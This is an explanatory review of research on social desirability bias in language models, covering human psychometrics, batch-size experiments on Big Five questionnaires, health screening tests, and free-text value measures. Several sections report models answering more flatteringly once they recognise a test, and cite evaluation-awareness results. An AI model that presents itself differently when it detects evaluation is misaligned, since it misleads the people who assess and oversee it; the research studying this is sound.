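# Social desirability bias in language models and the risk of making models alike

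## What social desirability bias is in people, and what it could mean for a language model

Social desirability bias is the tendency to answer questions in the way others would approve of. When surveys ask people about drug use, voting, charity or their character, respondents overreport what their society admires and underreport what it condemns. The bias most affects self-reports, in which respondents rate statements about themselves, because the person supplying the information has a motive to look good. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the models also tend to describe themselves too favorably.

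Some researchers claim that a model's self-reports differ from the results of indirect measures, which infer its traits or values from free text, sentence completions or choices. Some add that training with too much emphasis on desirable answers will make models alike and erase minority outlooks. These are separate claims, since people could all flatter themselves on a questionnaire and still differ in most other ways.

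### From a property of statements to a motive in people

The American psychologist Allen Edwards brought the subject into personality testing in 1953. One group of students rated how desirable various traits were, and a second group marked the traits that described them. The more desirable the first group rated a trait, the more students in the second group marked it. The relationship was close enough to raise the question of whether such a test measures personality or desirability.

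Pedregon (2008), in *The correlation between social desirability and endorsement rate of test items*, found the same pattern with 286 participants and two newer tests. The correlations between an item's desirability and how true people said it was of themselves were .857 and .810, where 1 would be a perfect match. Descriptions of friends and family tracked desirability almost as closely, but for descriptions of people in general the correlations were below .45. This difference is hard to reconcile with the innocent explanation that desirable traits are simply common, unless people judge strangers too harshly.

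Edwards also built a scale to measure the bias, using 39 true-or-false statements from the MMPI, a clinical inventory of psychiatric symptoms. Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, saw a flaw in it. A student who denies having fitful sleep may be trying to look good, or may sleep well. Most students have few psychiatric symptoms, so a high score could simply reflect good health.

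Their replacement, the Marlowe-Crowne scale, has 33 statements about conduct that the culture approves of but hardly anyone manages. Respondents earn a point for marking "I have never intensely disliked anyone" true, and another for marking "I like to gossip at times" false. A person could honestly claim a few of these virtues but probably not thirty, and the average score in a sample of 120 students was 13.7. Among 37 students who took both scales and the MMPI's main scales, the MMPI's measure of psychasthenia (roughly, obsessive worry) correlated at −.80 with Edwards's scale but only −.30 with the new one. The sample is small, but the gap supports the suspicion that Edwards's scale largely measured the absence of symptoms.

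The new scale also changed how psychologists understood the bias. Edwards had treated desirability as a property of statements. Crowne (1983), looking back on the work in *This Week's Citation Classic*, described a motive to win approval by presenting oneself well. In later experiments, high scorers were more conforming, more cautious and easier to persuade than people who described themselves frankly, so the bias extended to behavior outside the test.

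Delroy Paulhus then split the motive in two, in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (1984). Impression management is deliberately presenting oneself favorably to an audience, while self-deception is sincerely believing a flattering picture of oneself. UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)* page shows that Paulhus's later questionnaire has a subscale for each. The self-deception subscale includes "I am a completely rational person." The impression management subscale includes "Once in a while I laugh at a dirty joke," which someone trying to look good would tend to deny. The 1984 paper also compared anonymous with public conditions. Scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose most in public, as expected if an audience prompts it. Researchers can try the same manipulation on a model by varying the cues that somebody is evaluating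 it.

### Likert items, the Big Five and the Schwartz values

Most questionnaires in this literature consist of Likert items, which are statements that the respondent rates on a numbered scale. For example, a respondent might rate "Avoid contact with others" from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). The researcher then combines the ratings of many items into a score.

That item measures extraversion, one of the Big Five personality traits. The others are openness to ideas and experience, conscientiousness, agreeableness, and neuroticism (a proneness to anxiety and low mood). *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) starts from a widely used public inventory of 100 statements, each labeled with a trait and a keying direction of +1 or −1. Agreeing with a +1 statement raises the trait score. "Avoid contact with others" is keyed −1 for extraversion, so the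 researcher reverses the rating before adding it to the score.

People find some Big Five traits more desirable than others. In *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* (Bäckström and Björklund, 2020), 50 Swedish students rated the desirability of Big Five items on a nine-point scale. Items about being dutiful averaged 6.36, and items about being depressed averaged 2.15. A flattering Big Five profile is therefore recognisable by high scores on four traits and a low score on neuroticism.

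An earlier paper by the same two psychologists, *Social desirability in personality inventories* (Bäckström and Björklund, 2013), explains how this affects a rating, using a hypothetical example of two equally extraverted people. One rates only the behaviour each statement describes. The other also senses how much the statement would appeal to people in general, and raises the rating slightly if the appeal is strong. Their extraversion scores then differ for a reason unrelated to extraversion. They would give the same rating to a statement without that appeal.

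The Schwartz values, named after the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, describe what people find important. The ten values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Someone who ranks power first, for example, will usually rank universalism (concern for all people and for nature) low. Each item in one common questionnaire describes a person in a line or two, and respondents rate on a six-point scale how much that person is like them. One item that counts toward power describes someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things. Flattering answers are harder to spot here because each of the ten values is admired by some people. Still, people in most countries rank benevolence near the top and power near the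 bottom, and a respondent who wants approval can easily guess this.

High ratings can also come from acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Researchers separate it from social desirability bias by balancing the key, so that agreeing raises the trait score on half the items and lowers it on the other half. On a test with ten extraversion items rated from 1 to 5, five of them reversed, a respondent who answers 4 to everything contradicts himself. He gets 5 × 4 = 20 from the straight items and 5 × (6 − 4) = 10 from the reversed ones, for a total of 30, the midpoint of the possible range. A respondent who wants to look sociable answers 5 to the straight items and 1 to the reversed ones, and scores the full 50. Paulhus and Vazire recommend balancing the key in *The Self-Report Method*, a guide for researchers new to such tests, but add that items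 keyed in opposite directions correlate less well, so the scale looks less reliable and may seem to measure two things instead of one.

### How psychologists try to get round the bias

A balanced key does not stop respondents from reading each statement and picking the admirable answer. Paulhus and Vazire recommend reducing this bias before the answers come in. The test-writer can choose neutral statements, or use forced choice, in which the respondent compares two equally desirable statements and cannot claim both in full. The person giving the test can promise anonymity. Paulhus and Vazire advise against the popular method of measuring the bias with a separate scale and subtracting it statistically, because this tends to remove real differences in personality along with the bias.

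Neutral wording reduces social desirability bias but doesn't eliminate it. Bäckström and Björklund reworded a whole inventory this way, changing "Like order", for example, to "Am only pleased if things are put in systematic order". Average desirability fell from 6.55 to 5.67, where 5 is neutral. In the original inventory, the more desirable an item was, the more closely it was related to a general tendency to rate oneself well (a correlation of .72). After rewording, the correlation was only .09. This drop in correlation probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, because they calculated the general tendency from the difference between the two inventories.

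Indirect measures go further and do not ask people to describe themselves. In the Thematic Apperception Test, the respondent tells a story about an ambiguous picture, and a trained scorer codes how the characters think, feel and treat each other. In sentence completion, the respondent finishes a line such as "When someone criticises me, I", and the scorer interprets the ending. Researchers hope that people cannot make their answers look better when they do not know how the answers will be interpreted.

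Some questionnaires fall in between. The Narcissistic Personality Inventory, for example, counts how often respondents choose a grandiose option on topics such as leadership, storytelling and looks, without ever asking them whether they are narcissistic.

Paulhus and Vazire report that questions with a hidden purpose have mostly turned out less valid than obvious ones, and that respondents guess at the purpose anyway, each in their own way. Free text is also problematic because someone must decide which words count as signs of which trait. People's Big Five self-ratings correlate at about .40 to .60 with the pooled ratings of others who know them well, and their link to observed behaviour is usually modest. Two measures of the same person therefore often disagree even without flattery. For a gap between direct and indirect measures of a model to count as social desirability bias, it should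 at least run in the socially approved direction, and even then someone has to show that the indirect measure is better.

### Why training might teach approved answers

*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model acquires its habits in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word across an enormous body of human writing. In alignment training, which follows, people compare or grade the model's answers, or another model does so from a list of written principles, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. The grader sees little besides the answer. If one draft describes the assistant as patient and even-tempered and another describes it as irritable and careless, most graders will probably prefer the first, and the reward does not depend on whether the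 description is accurate. Over many thousands of such comparisons, a model could learn to describe itself in ways that graders approve of.

This mechanism is plausible but not firmly established. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) think it likely that human biases enter through both the human-written training text and human feedback, but their experiments do not separate the two. Pretraining alone might be enough, given how much flattering self-description people have written. Not every test finds a strong effect, however. Malberg and colleagues tested for 30 biases in management decisions, scoring each from −1 to 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.65 for seeking needless information but only 0.09 for social desirability bias.

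### Three readings of a flattering self-report

Suppose a model rates itself as very agreeable and hardly neurotic. The Marlowe-Crowne approach is little help in judging this answer, because it depends on knowing what is improbable for the respondent. A person who denies ever having felt like smashing things is probably not being entirely truthful, but a model that denies it may be accurately describing a system with no hands and perhaps no anger. Edwards's confusion between making a good impression and actually being healthy therefore returns, and the model's answer can be read in at least three ways.

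The model's questionnaire answers may hide a stable tendency, such as a readiness to deceive or a desire for power. This possibility is closest to impression management, though it does not require the model to intend anything. Two findings together would support it. The first is that the model describes itself more favourably when the prompt signals an evaluation, while its behaviour on ordinary tasks stays the same. The second is that several unrelated indirect measures give the same, less flattering profile. Without the second finding, there is evidence that the answers are distorted, but not that they hide any particular tendency.

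Alternatively, the self-report may be accurate because training produced the disposition it describes. Developers reward courtesy and patience, and a model that becomes courteous and patient is correct to rate itself highly on those traits. Paulhus and Vazire note that people's flattering self-presentation can similarly become part of an honest self-image with enough repetition or reward. If the model's self-report is accurate, its high ratings should persist under neutral wording and forced choice, and they should match how it treats its users. The most telling comparison would be between a model before and after alignment training, since its self-report and conduct should change together.

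The answers may also be learned text that doesn't reflect any stable disposition. Personality tests, and people's answers to them, are common in the writing that models learn from, so a model may complete a questionnaire in the usual way even if its ratings have no connection to anything else it does. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) raises this worry about rating scales in general, and Ye and colleagues treat the question as unsettled in the field. This explanation would be more likely if the ratings changed with the wording or order of the items, if they predicted no behaviour, or if indirect measures disagreed with each other as much as with the questionnaire. Steady ratings would not rule it out, because a model could also repeat learned answers consistently.

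Some evidence fits both readings. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cautions that personality scores may partly reflect social desirability bias instead of stable traits, citing work in which models' answers became more flattering once they could infer that they were being evaluated. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), which gave models a Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, reports such a shift. Either a hidden disposition or a learned habit of writing flattering answers wherever the text looks like a test would explain it. The right reading may also differ between traits in the same model. Training that rewards courtesy in every conversation may well produce real courtesy, while the same model's rating for "enjoys large parties" doesn't correspond to anything it does.

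## A personality questionnaire given in batches of different sizes

The claim that models describe themselves more favorably once they detect a test comes mainly from one experiment, published in PNAS Nexus in 2024. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave eight models a standard 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many items each model saw at once. In the smallest batches, the model rated a single item from 1 to 5, and the next item came in a new chat session with no record of the first. In the largest, it received 20 items in one prompt and replied with 20 numbers.

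Twenty statements about things like enjoying parties look like a personality test, which is hard to recognize from a single statement. The items were the same in every condition, so a model with a fixed picture of itself should rate them roughly the same whatever the batch size.

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored differently when it was given more questionnaire items per prompt. Its openness score rose from 3.31 with one item per prompt to 4.09 with twenty, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness also rose. The average shift across the five traits was 0.82 points, or 1.20 human standard deviations. An average person whose score on a trait rose that much would score higher than nearly 90% of the population. In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), an interview with two of the researchers, Johannes Eichstaedt calls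 the effect size "insane" and says that it never occurs in people.

To compare models, Salecha and colleagues used batches of ten items instead of twenty. The table gives the average change in each model's trait scores between one item per prompt and ten.

| Model | Developer | Shift in points | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Meta | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 0.22 | 0.29 |
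| PaLM 2 | Google | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 0.71 | 1.06 |

All eight models showed the bias, and Salecha and colleagues conclude that larger and more recent models show more of it. The pattern holds among models from the same developer. Llama 3 shifted about five times as far as Llama 2, and Claude 3 Opus about twice as far as the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. It does not hold across developers, since Haiku came out two years after text-davinci-002 but shifted slightly less. Size, age and training method also changed together from one model to the next, so comparing these eight models cannot show which of the three matters. The paper dates all its experiments to August–December 2023, but Claude 3 and Llama 3 came out in 2024. The experiments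 therefore probably ran over a longer period.

### Recognising the test

Salecha and colleagues think that the models infer from the items that someone is evaluating them. To check whether the models could do this, the researchers showed them randomly chosen items and asked where the items came from. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5.

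The models that recognised the test more reliably also tended to shift further. This is weak evidence on its own, because more capable models are probably better at recognising tests and may differ in many other ways. The correlation is also loose. The paper gives only one recognition figure for Claude 3. If that figure applies to Haiku, Haiku recognised the test far more often than PaLM 2 or GPT-3.5 but shifted less than either.

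A second experiment is more convincing because it changes what the prompt says about the test without changing the items. When the prompt told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five personality survey, its answers became more socially desirable even with only one item in the prompt. Naming the test had about the same effect as presenting five items together.

So recognition can produce a shift without influence from neighbouring items, but it may not produce the whole shift. GPT-4 already recognised the test more than 90% of the time with five items, yet its shift still grew from 1.06 standard deviations in batches of ten to 1.20 in batches of twenty. Perhaps the model became more certain with each added item, or perhaps larger batches also affect the answers in some other way.

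The words "Big Five personality survey" suggest that somebody may be judging the answers, but they also identify a familiar type of document, so a learned habit of filling in questionnaires could also explain the shift. Eichstaedt gives a similar explanation in the Stanford HAI interview. He suspects that models picked up the behaviour from their training text, that human feedback reinforced it, and that a questionnaire activates what they learned. He adds that nobody told the models to answer personality surveys this way. Salecha is more cautious and finds it hard to tie the effect to any one phase of training.

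### Paraphrases, item order and reversed items

Models might have memorised these items and their usual answers, so Salecha and colleagues paraphrased the questionnaire by hand. The shift stayed about the same. It also persisted across three ways of ordering the items, including complete randomisation, and at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, where temperature controls how random a model's output is. These controls make it unlikely that the result depends on exact wording or a particular question order. They do not make the test harder to recognise, since the paraphrased items still look like part of a personality questionnaire.

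Acquiescence bias was a more serious alternative explanation. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* gave models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. Its main finding, which it called highly unusual for humans, was that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. If larger batches make a model agree more, some of its trait scores could rise even if it has no preference for desirable answers.

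To test this, Salecha and colleagues reversed all the items by adding negations. Agreeing with a hypothetical item such as "I do not make friends easily" would lower the extraversion score. If GPT-4 agreed more with everything in larger batches, it would now look less extraverted as the batches grew. Instead the bias persisted at 0.37 points, or 0.54 human standard deviations. Acquiescence therefore cannot be the whole cause, because the model has to disagree more with unflattering statements in larger batches to produce that result.

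Acquiescence probably did not cause the half of the shift that disappeared. With only positively worded items, GPT-4 shifted by 1.15 standard deviations. If agreement added to the shift on positive items and subtracted the same amount on reversed ones, the original questionnaire, which mixes the two kinds, should have produced a shift near the middle, at about 0.85. Instead, the shift was about 1.2, as high as in the positive version. Reversed wording may weaken the shift because the negations confuse the model or make the statements look less like an ordinary personality test.

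Reversing the items was the only change that reduced the bias much, and nearly half of the bias remained. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* uses a more thorough remedy, forced choice, in which the model must pick between equally desirable statements.

### Consistency between answers

Presenting items in a batch also changes how the model produces its answers. A language model writes its ratings one after another, and each rating becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next. If it has just given itself a 4 for being talkative, a 2 for being withdrawn follows naturally. When each item has its own session, the model has no earlier answers to match.

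A model that keeps its answers consistent could turn a small tendency into a large one without recognising anything. GPT-4's one-item scores already leaned slightly toward the desirable side of the midpoint, at 3.31 for openness and 2.87 for neuroticism. In a batch, a few early answers with that lean could make later answers lean the same way. Randomising the order doesn't remove the problem, because a model can be consistent in any order.

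When the prompt named the test and contained only one item, GPT-4 had no earlier ratings to match, yet it shifted about as far as it did with five items. A shift of that size therefore doesn't require consistency. The design can't separate the effects of consistency and growing recognition on the additional shift in batches of ten and twenty. Showing the model twenty items and asking it to rate only one could separate them, because the model would have all the clues that this was a test but no earlier answers to match.

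### Whether the single-item answer is a fair baseline

Calling the shift a bias assumes that the one-item answer is closer to the truth. That would be reasonable for a person caught off guard by the question, but a model's one-item answer may have a more ordinary explanation.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 models, with every item in a fresh context. They then split each model's ratings into a trait and a response bias, meaning a habit of answering toward one end of the scale whatever the item says. Let *F* be the average rating on items where agreement raises the trait score, *R* the average on items where agreement lowers it, and *m* the midpoint of the scale, which is 3. Then:

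- trait = *m* + (*F* − *R*) / 2
- response bias = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − *m*

A respondent who averages 4.5 on the first kind of item and 1.5 on the second has a trait score of 4.5 and no response bias. The respondent in the earlier example who answers 4 to everything has a moderate trait score of 3 but a response bias of +1.

The models resembled that respondent much more than people do. Their trait scores clustered near the midpoint, and response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between them, depending on the trait, compared with 9–16% among 20,993 people. Five of the models gave the same number to every item. Some models favoured high numbers and others low ones, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the bias.

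GPT-4's moderate one-item scores could have the same cause. If so, its answers had little relation to the items when it saw them one at a time, and followed the items' desirability in larger batches. The one-item answers would then not have been a candid self-description that the model later abandoned. This explanation is less certain for GPT-4 because 46 of the 56 models were open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the ten proprietary ones showed less response bias. But Meyer and colleagues found substantial instability even in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, whose profiles changed depending on which kind of item was used to score them.

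For newer models, comparing small and large batches may instead understate the effect of recognition, because a single item may be enough to reveal the test, and recognition would then affect both batch sizes. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, sees one item, names the Big Five inventory it comes from and identifies extraversion as the trait.

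### Health questionnaires

Salecha and colleagues expected their result to extend to other tests that are as common in training text as the Big Five. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, tested this with questionnaires on anxiety (the GAD-7), depression (the PHQ-9), alcohol use (the AUDIT) and general lifestyle (the FANTASTIC assessment). Four OpenAI models answered them in April 2025. O'Malley presented each item alone in one condition and the whole questionnaire at once in the other, with 100 trials of each.

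The prompt asked the models to imagine being "a random member of the public" rather than to describe themselves, so they were closer to simulated respondents. The table shows their average scores when items were given one at a time and when they were given together, beside averages that O'Malley takes from large surveys of people. A high score is bad on the first three questionnaires and good on the last.

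| Questionnaire | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–21) | 15.8 → 7.7 | 13.0 → 7.6 | 14.1 → 8.5 | 13.3 → 10.1 | about 3 |
| Depression (0–27) | 17.5 → 5.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.5 → 11.2 | about 3 |
| Alcohol (0–40) | 2.5 → 5.2 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 11.7 → 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Lifestyle (up to 100) | 61.6 → 75.2 | 64.4 → 72.6 | 60.9 → 72.8 | 59.6 → 70.8 | 73.9 |

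In 14 of the 16 comparisons, the answers became significantly more desirable when the model received the whole questionnaire at once. Both exceptions were on alcohol, where GPT-4o's answers barely changed and GPT-4o mini's indicated more drinking. Model size doesn't explain the pattern. The two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, shifted most on alcohol, where the GPT-4o models already had low scores. GPT-4o mini shifted most on anxiety and depression.

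The one-item baseline looks even less trustworthy here than in the personality experiment. When answering one item at a time as a random member of the public, all four models gave scores indicating moderate to severe anxiety and depression. When they saw the whole questionnaire, each of the 14 significant shifts brought their scores closer to the human average. O'Malley doesn't test the models against these averages statistically, because the averages come from particular populations and the prompt specified no age, sex or country. The human averages may also be too favourable, because they are self-reports. Still, a model whose depression score moves from 17.5 to 5.6 may simply have recognised the questionnaire and become better at imitating an ordinary person.

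O'Malley also considers whether a whole questionnaire, which makes the prompt longer and more clinical, might change the answers even if the model doesn't detect an evaluation. A model might also give middling answers when it has no context. That could explain some of the high one-item scores for anxiety and depression, but not the one-item alcohol scores, which were already well below the middle of the scale. O'Malley concludes that social desirability bias is the simplest explanation given earlier work, but that this design cannot establish it. A better design would surround each item with enough neutral filler to match the questionnaire's length, or keep the length fixed and change only whether the prompt reveals its purpose.

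The study reports effect sizes of up to 8.6 standard deviations, but the unit is the spread of one model's repeated answers, which is very small. In human standard deviations, the largest shift was 3.4, for GPT-4o mini on depression.

### Promising a model confidentiality

If models flatter themselves because someone may judge them, their answers should be more candid when they expect privacy. To test this, Malberg and colleagues used 16 statements from the Marlowe-Crowne scale, leaving out the other 17 because they concern emotions, thoughts or real-world dealings that do not apply to a model. The models rated how true each statement was of them on a seven-point scale. The researchers told the models in one prompt that the answer would stay confidential, and in another that it would become public and traceable to the model.

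A model scored 1 on an item if it admitted to undesirable behaviour in confidence and then chose the desirable answer in public, and −1 if it did the reverse. GPT-4o scored only 0.09, close to the average of 0.07 across 20 models. A program that answered at random scored 0.03.

This result shows that the promise of confidentiality made little difference. It does not show that the models lack social desirability bias, because a model that gives the flattering answer both times scores zero, however flattering the answer is. Paulhus found that people present themselves more favourably in public. Models, by contrast, seem to shift very little when the audience changes but a good deal when the text looks like a test, which fits a learned way of filling in questionnaires better than a motive to impress someone. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the two experiments used different models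 and different statements, and a model may give little weight to a promise of confidentiality in a prompt.

Another way to study recognition is to disguise the items. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) rewrote 84 items from a Big Five inventory and a Schwartz values questionnaire to make it less obvious what each one measured, while keeping the response format and scoring the same. The paper compares four models before and after instruction tuning, the part of alignment training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the original items, tuning made the ratings differ more from one trait or value to another. This effect was smaller on the disguised items for all four models.

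The bias stayed about as strong when Salecha and colleagues paraphrased the items, so the important clue is probably an item's evident purpose, not its exact words. With only four pairs, however, even a result in which all four agree falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .0625).

### Evidence from newer models

The models that Salecha and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and newer models have also replaced the ones O'Malley tested. Later studies support parts of the original finding but did not repeat the experiment.

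Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons*, gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Where they could compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version, alignment training had shifted the scores toward desirable traits. This supports Eichstaedt's suspicion that the last stage of training contributes to flattering answers. It doesn't show whether training changed only the answers or also the behavior they describe.

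Zierahn and colleagues also found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. They conclude that the inventory was not measuring in models what it measures in people, because four of the five traits merged almost completely into one. The small differences in scores therefore don't show that the models are alike, since two models with the same score could still differ in most of what they write.

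Models can still recognize evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor.

Newer models still describe themselves favourably, except on extraversion. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave a Big Five inventory to OpenAI's GPT-5 twenty times. The model averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness, against 3.55 among people, and 2.11 for neuroticism, against 3.04. Those gaps are about 1.6 and 1.1 human standard deviations. Its openness and agreeableness were also above the human averages. Its extraversion score was 3.10, slightly below the human average of 3.18, whereas GPT-3.5 had scored 3.78.

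A general pull toward desirable answers should have raised extraversion too, as it did for GPT-4 in the larger batches. Perhaps training now rewards care and calm more than sociability, or GPT-5 treats questions about parties as not applying to it. The study didn't vary the number of items per prompt, so it can't show whether GPT-5 would produce the same profile if given the items one at a time.

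## Values read from free text instead of questionnaires

In the experiments so far, models rated ready-made statements. Other researchers infer a model's values from text it writes in its own words. If models describe themselves flatteringly in questionnaires, free text might show what they leave out. For example, a 2025 review reports that models avoid mentioning hedonism when asked about their values, but reveal it indirectly. The evidence comes from three methods, ValueLex, Generative Psychometrics for Values and the Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach, and most of it goes against the idea that free text shows what questionnaires miss.

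### ValueLex

In *Beyond Human Norms*, Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) doubted that a theory of human values would fit language models, so they built a new list of values from the models' own vocabulary. Their method, ValueLex, assumes that a group's language comes to have a single word for each value that matters to the group. Psychologists used a similar assumption about personality to arrive at the Big Five traits.

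ValueLex first asked more than 30 models about their values directly, using 15 prompts such as "List the words that most accurately represent your value system". It counted each combination of model and output randomness settings as a respondent, for a total of 525. The answers contained 43,884 words, of which only 197 were different. Factor analysis then grouped words that tended to appear in the same answers, a second step grouped words with similar meanings, and GPT-4 named the groups. The three resulting broad values were competence (accuracy, efficiency), character (empathy, kindness) and integrity (fairness, transparency).

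To measure values indirectly, Biedma and colleagues adapted the Rotter Incomplete Sentences Blank, a psychological test from 1950, into 50 sentence beginnings such as "I secretly", "My greatest worry is" and "Other LLMs". Each model finishes each sentence several times. GPT-4 scores every ending from 0 (conflicts with the value) to 6 (agrees with it), with 3 as neutral. The model's score is the average, rescaled to between 0 and 1. On a small sample, GPT-4 agreed closely with human scorers, with a weighted kappa of 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement.

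ValueLex takes its values from the models' answers to the direct questions, so the sentence test cannot reveal a value that is missing from those answers. This makes ValueLex a poor tool for finding hidden values. It is more informative about the effects of training, because the researchers also put the questions to pretrained models that had not gone through alignment training. These models' answers contained 564 different words out of only 11,652, or one in every 21, compared with one in every 223 for the trained models. The pretrained models' answers included family, religion, money, marriage and leisure, while the trained models' answers included accuracy, transparency and professionalism.

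The completed sentences changed too. Pretrained models scored near neutral on every value. Instruction-tuned models scored slightly higher on all of them, and models with further alignment training scored higher still. Larger models leaned more toward competence and slightly less toward the other values.

This fits the idea that training teaches models an approved way to describe themselves. But a pretrained model only continues a text, so its output may not describe the model at all. Given the beginning "I", the pretrained Llama 2 produced text about a computer's memory and whether to upgrade it. A neutral score for such a sentence means the sentence is unrelated to the value. The 564 words probably also reflect the many people whose writing the models imitate. The count pools repeated answers from one model with answers from different models, so it can't show whether training made each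 model's own answers more alike, made different models more alike, or both.

A completed sentence is not necessarily more truthful than a rating. Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned model, finished the same sentence with "like to spend my free time reading books and learning new things". This answer is pleasant and conventional but false, since a language model has no free time. Social desirability bias produces the same kind of answer on questionnaires.

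### Generative Psychometrics for Values

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, avoid asking models about themselves. Their method, GPV for short, works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o writes five open questions for each value, most of them dilemmas. One asks what the model would do if it disagreed with its team's plan for a project.
2. The model under study answers in its own words.
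3. GPT-3.5 Turbo splits the answers into short statements that each express one attitude, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities".
4. A scoring model called ValueLlama decides whether each statement is relevant to a given value and, if so, whether it supports or opposes it. The researchers made ValueLlama by training Meta's Llama 3 8B on items from psychological questionnaires and on a large set of labelled examples.
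5. The average over all statements is the model's score for that value.

The score of a single statement *s* on a value *v* is

- score = P(support | *v*, *s*) − P(oppose | *v*, *s*)

If ValueLlama assigns a probability of 0.90 to support and 0.05 to opposition, the statement scores 0.85. Scores run from −1 to 1. Statements that ValueLlama classifies as irrelevant, or can't classify without more context, don't count toward the average. An average near 0 therefore usually means that supporting and opposing statements cancelled out.

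ValueLlama judged relevance correctly for 90.0% of 200 questionnaire statements about values that it had not seen in training, and support or opposition correctly for 91.5%. Always answering "support" would have scored 73% on the second task, because most of the statements supported their value. Questionnaire statements are shorter and clearer than a chatbot's thoughts on a dilemma, so accuracy in actual use may be lower.

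Ye and colleagues also tested GPV on people, using 791 blogs. They compared its scores with those of an established dictionary method, which counts words associated with each value. The two methods agreed only weakly. Correlations for the same value never exceeded 0.14 and were practically zero for hedonism and power. The researchers blame the dictionary, with some reason, since it treats any mention of money as a sign of power, for example. Still, GPV's scores for hedonism and power lack outside confirmation even in people.

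### Questionnaires and free text compared on 17 models

The GPV paper compares three measures, including ordinary self-report and GPV, on 17 models. The models include GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and six from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family, and all are now several generations old.

The third method, from *ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024), rewrites items from 44 questionnaires as requests for advice. A statement about equal rights becomes "Should I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities?" The model answers freely, and GPT-4 Turbo rates from 0 to 10 how far the answer leans toward yes. In Ren and colleagues' own study, all six models favoured benevolence, universalism, security and self-direction and scored low on power, but they differed on hedonism. Ren and colleagues suggest that the similarities may come from preferences shared by the people who rate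 training answers.

Schwartz's circle provides a first test, since values on opposite sides should correlate negatively. In the self-reports, almost all correlations between values were positive, even between opposites. Ye and colleagues explain that some models give higher ratings than others, whatever the item. Qwen1.5 1.8B, for example, scored 0.83 on nine of the ten values. Psychologists usually correct for this by subtracting each respondent's average rating. The corrected self-reports still did not form the circle, while GPV's scores came much closer.

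This is a serious fault in the questionnaires, but positive correlations everywhere suggest the response bias that Meyer and colleagues later found in a personality inventory, rather than social desirability bias. Social desirability bias would lead models to rate benevolence high and power low, and the stronger the bias, the more negative the correlation between the two would be.

A second test uses pairs of values from different theories that ought to go together. The table shows their correlations across the 17 models.

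| Pair of related values | Self-report | ValueBench | GPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty avoidance and discomfort with ambiguity | 0.09 | −0.17 | 0.65 |
| Individualism and self-direction | 0.21 | −0.38 | 0.61 |
| Indulgence and hedonism | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.65 |
| Concern for others and benevolence | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.57 |

GPV does best on three of the four pairs. With only 17 models, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, and models from one family are hardly independent. GPV also has a built-in advantage. It seems to score all values from the same pool of statements, since it gives achievement identical scores in the two value systems that include it. A remark about enjoying a holiday would then raise both hedonism and indulgence, whereas on a questionnaire the two scores come from different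 items. Ye and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that ValueLlama learned in training which values go together and its scores may be coherent for that reason.

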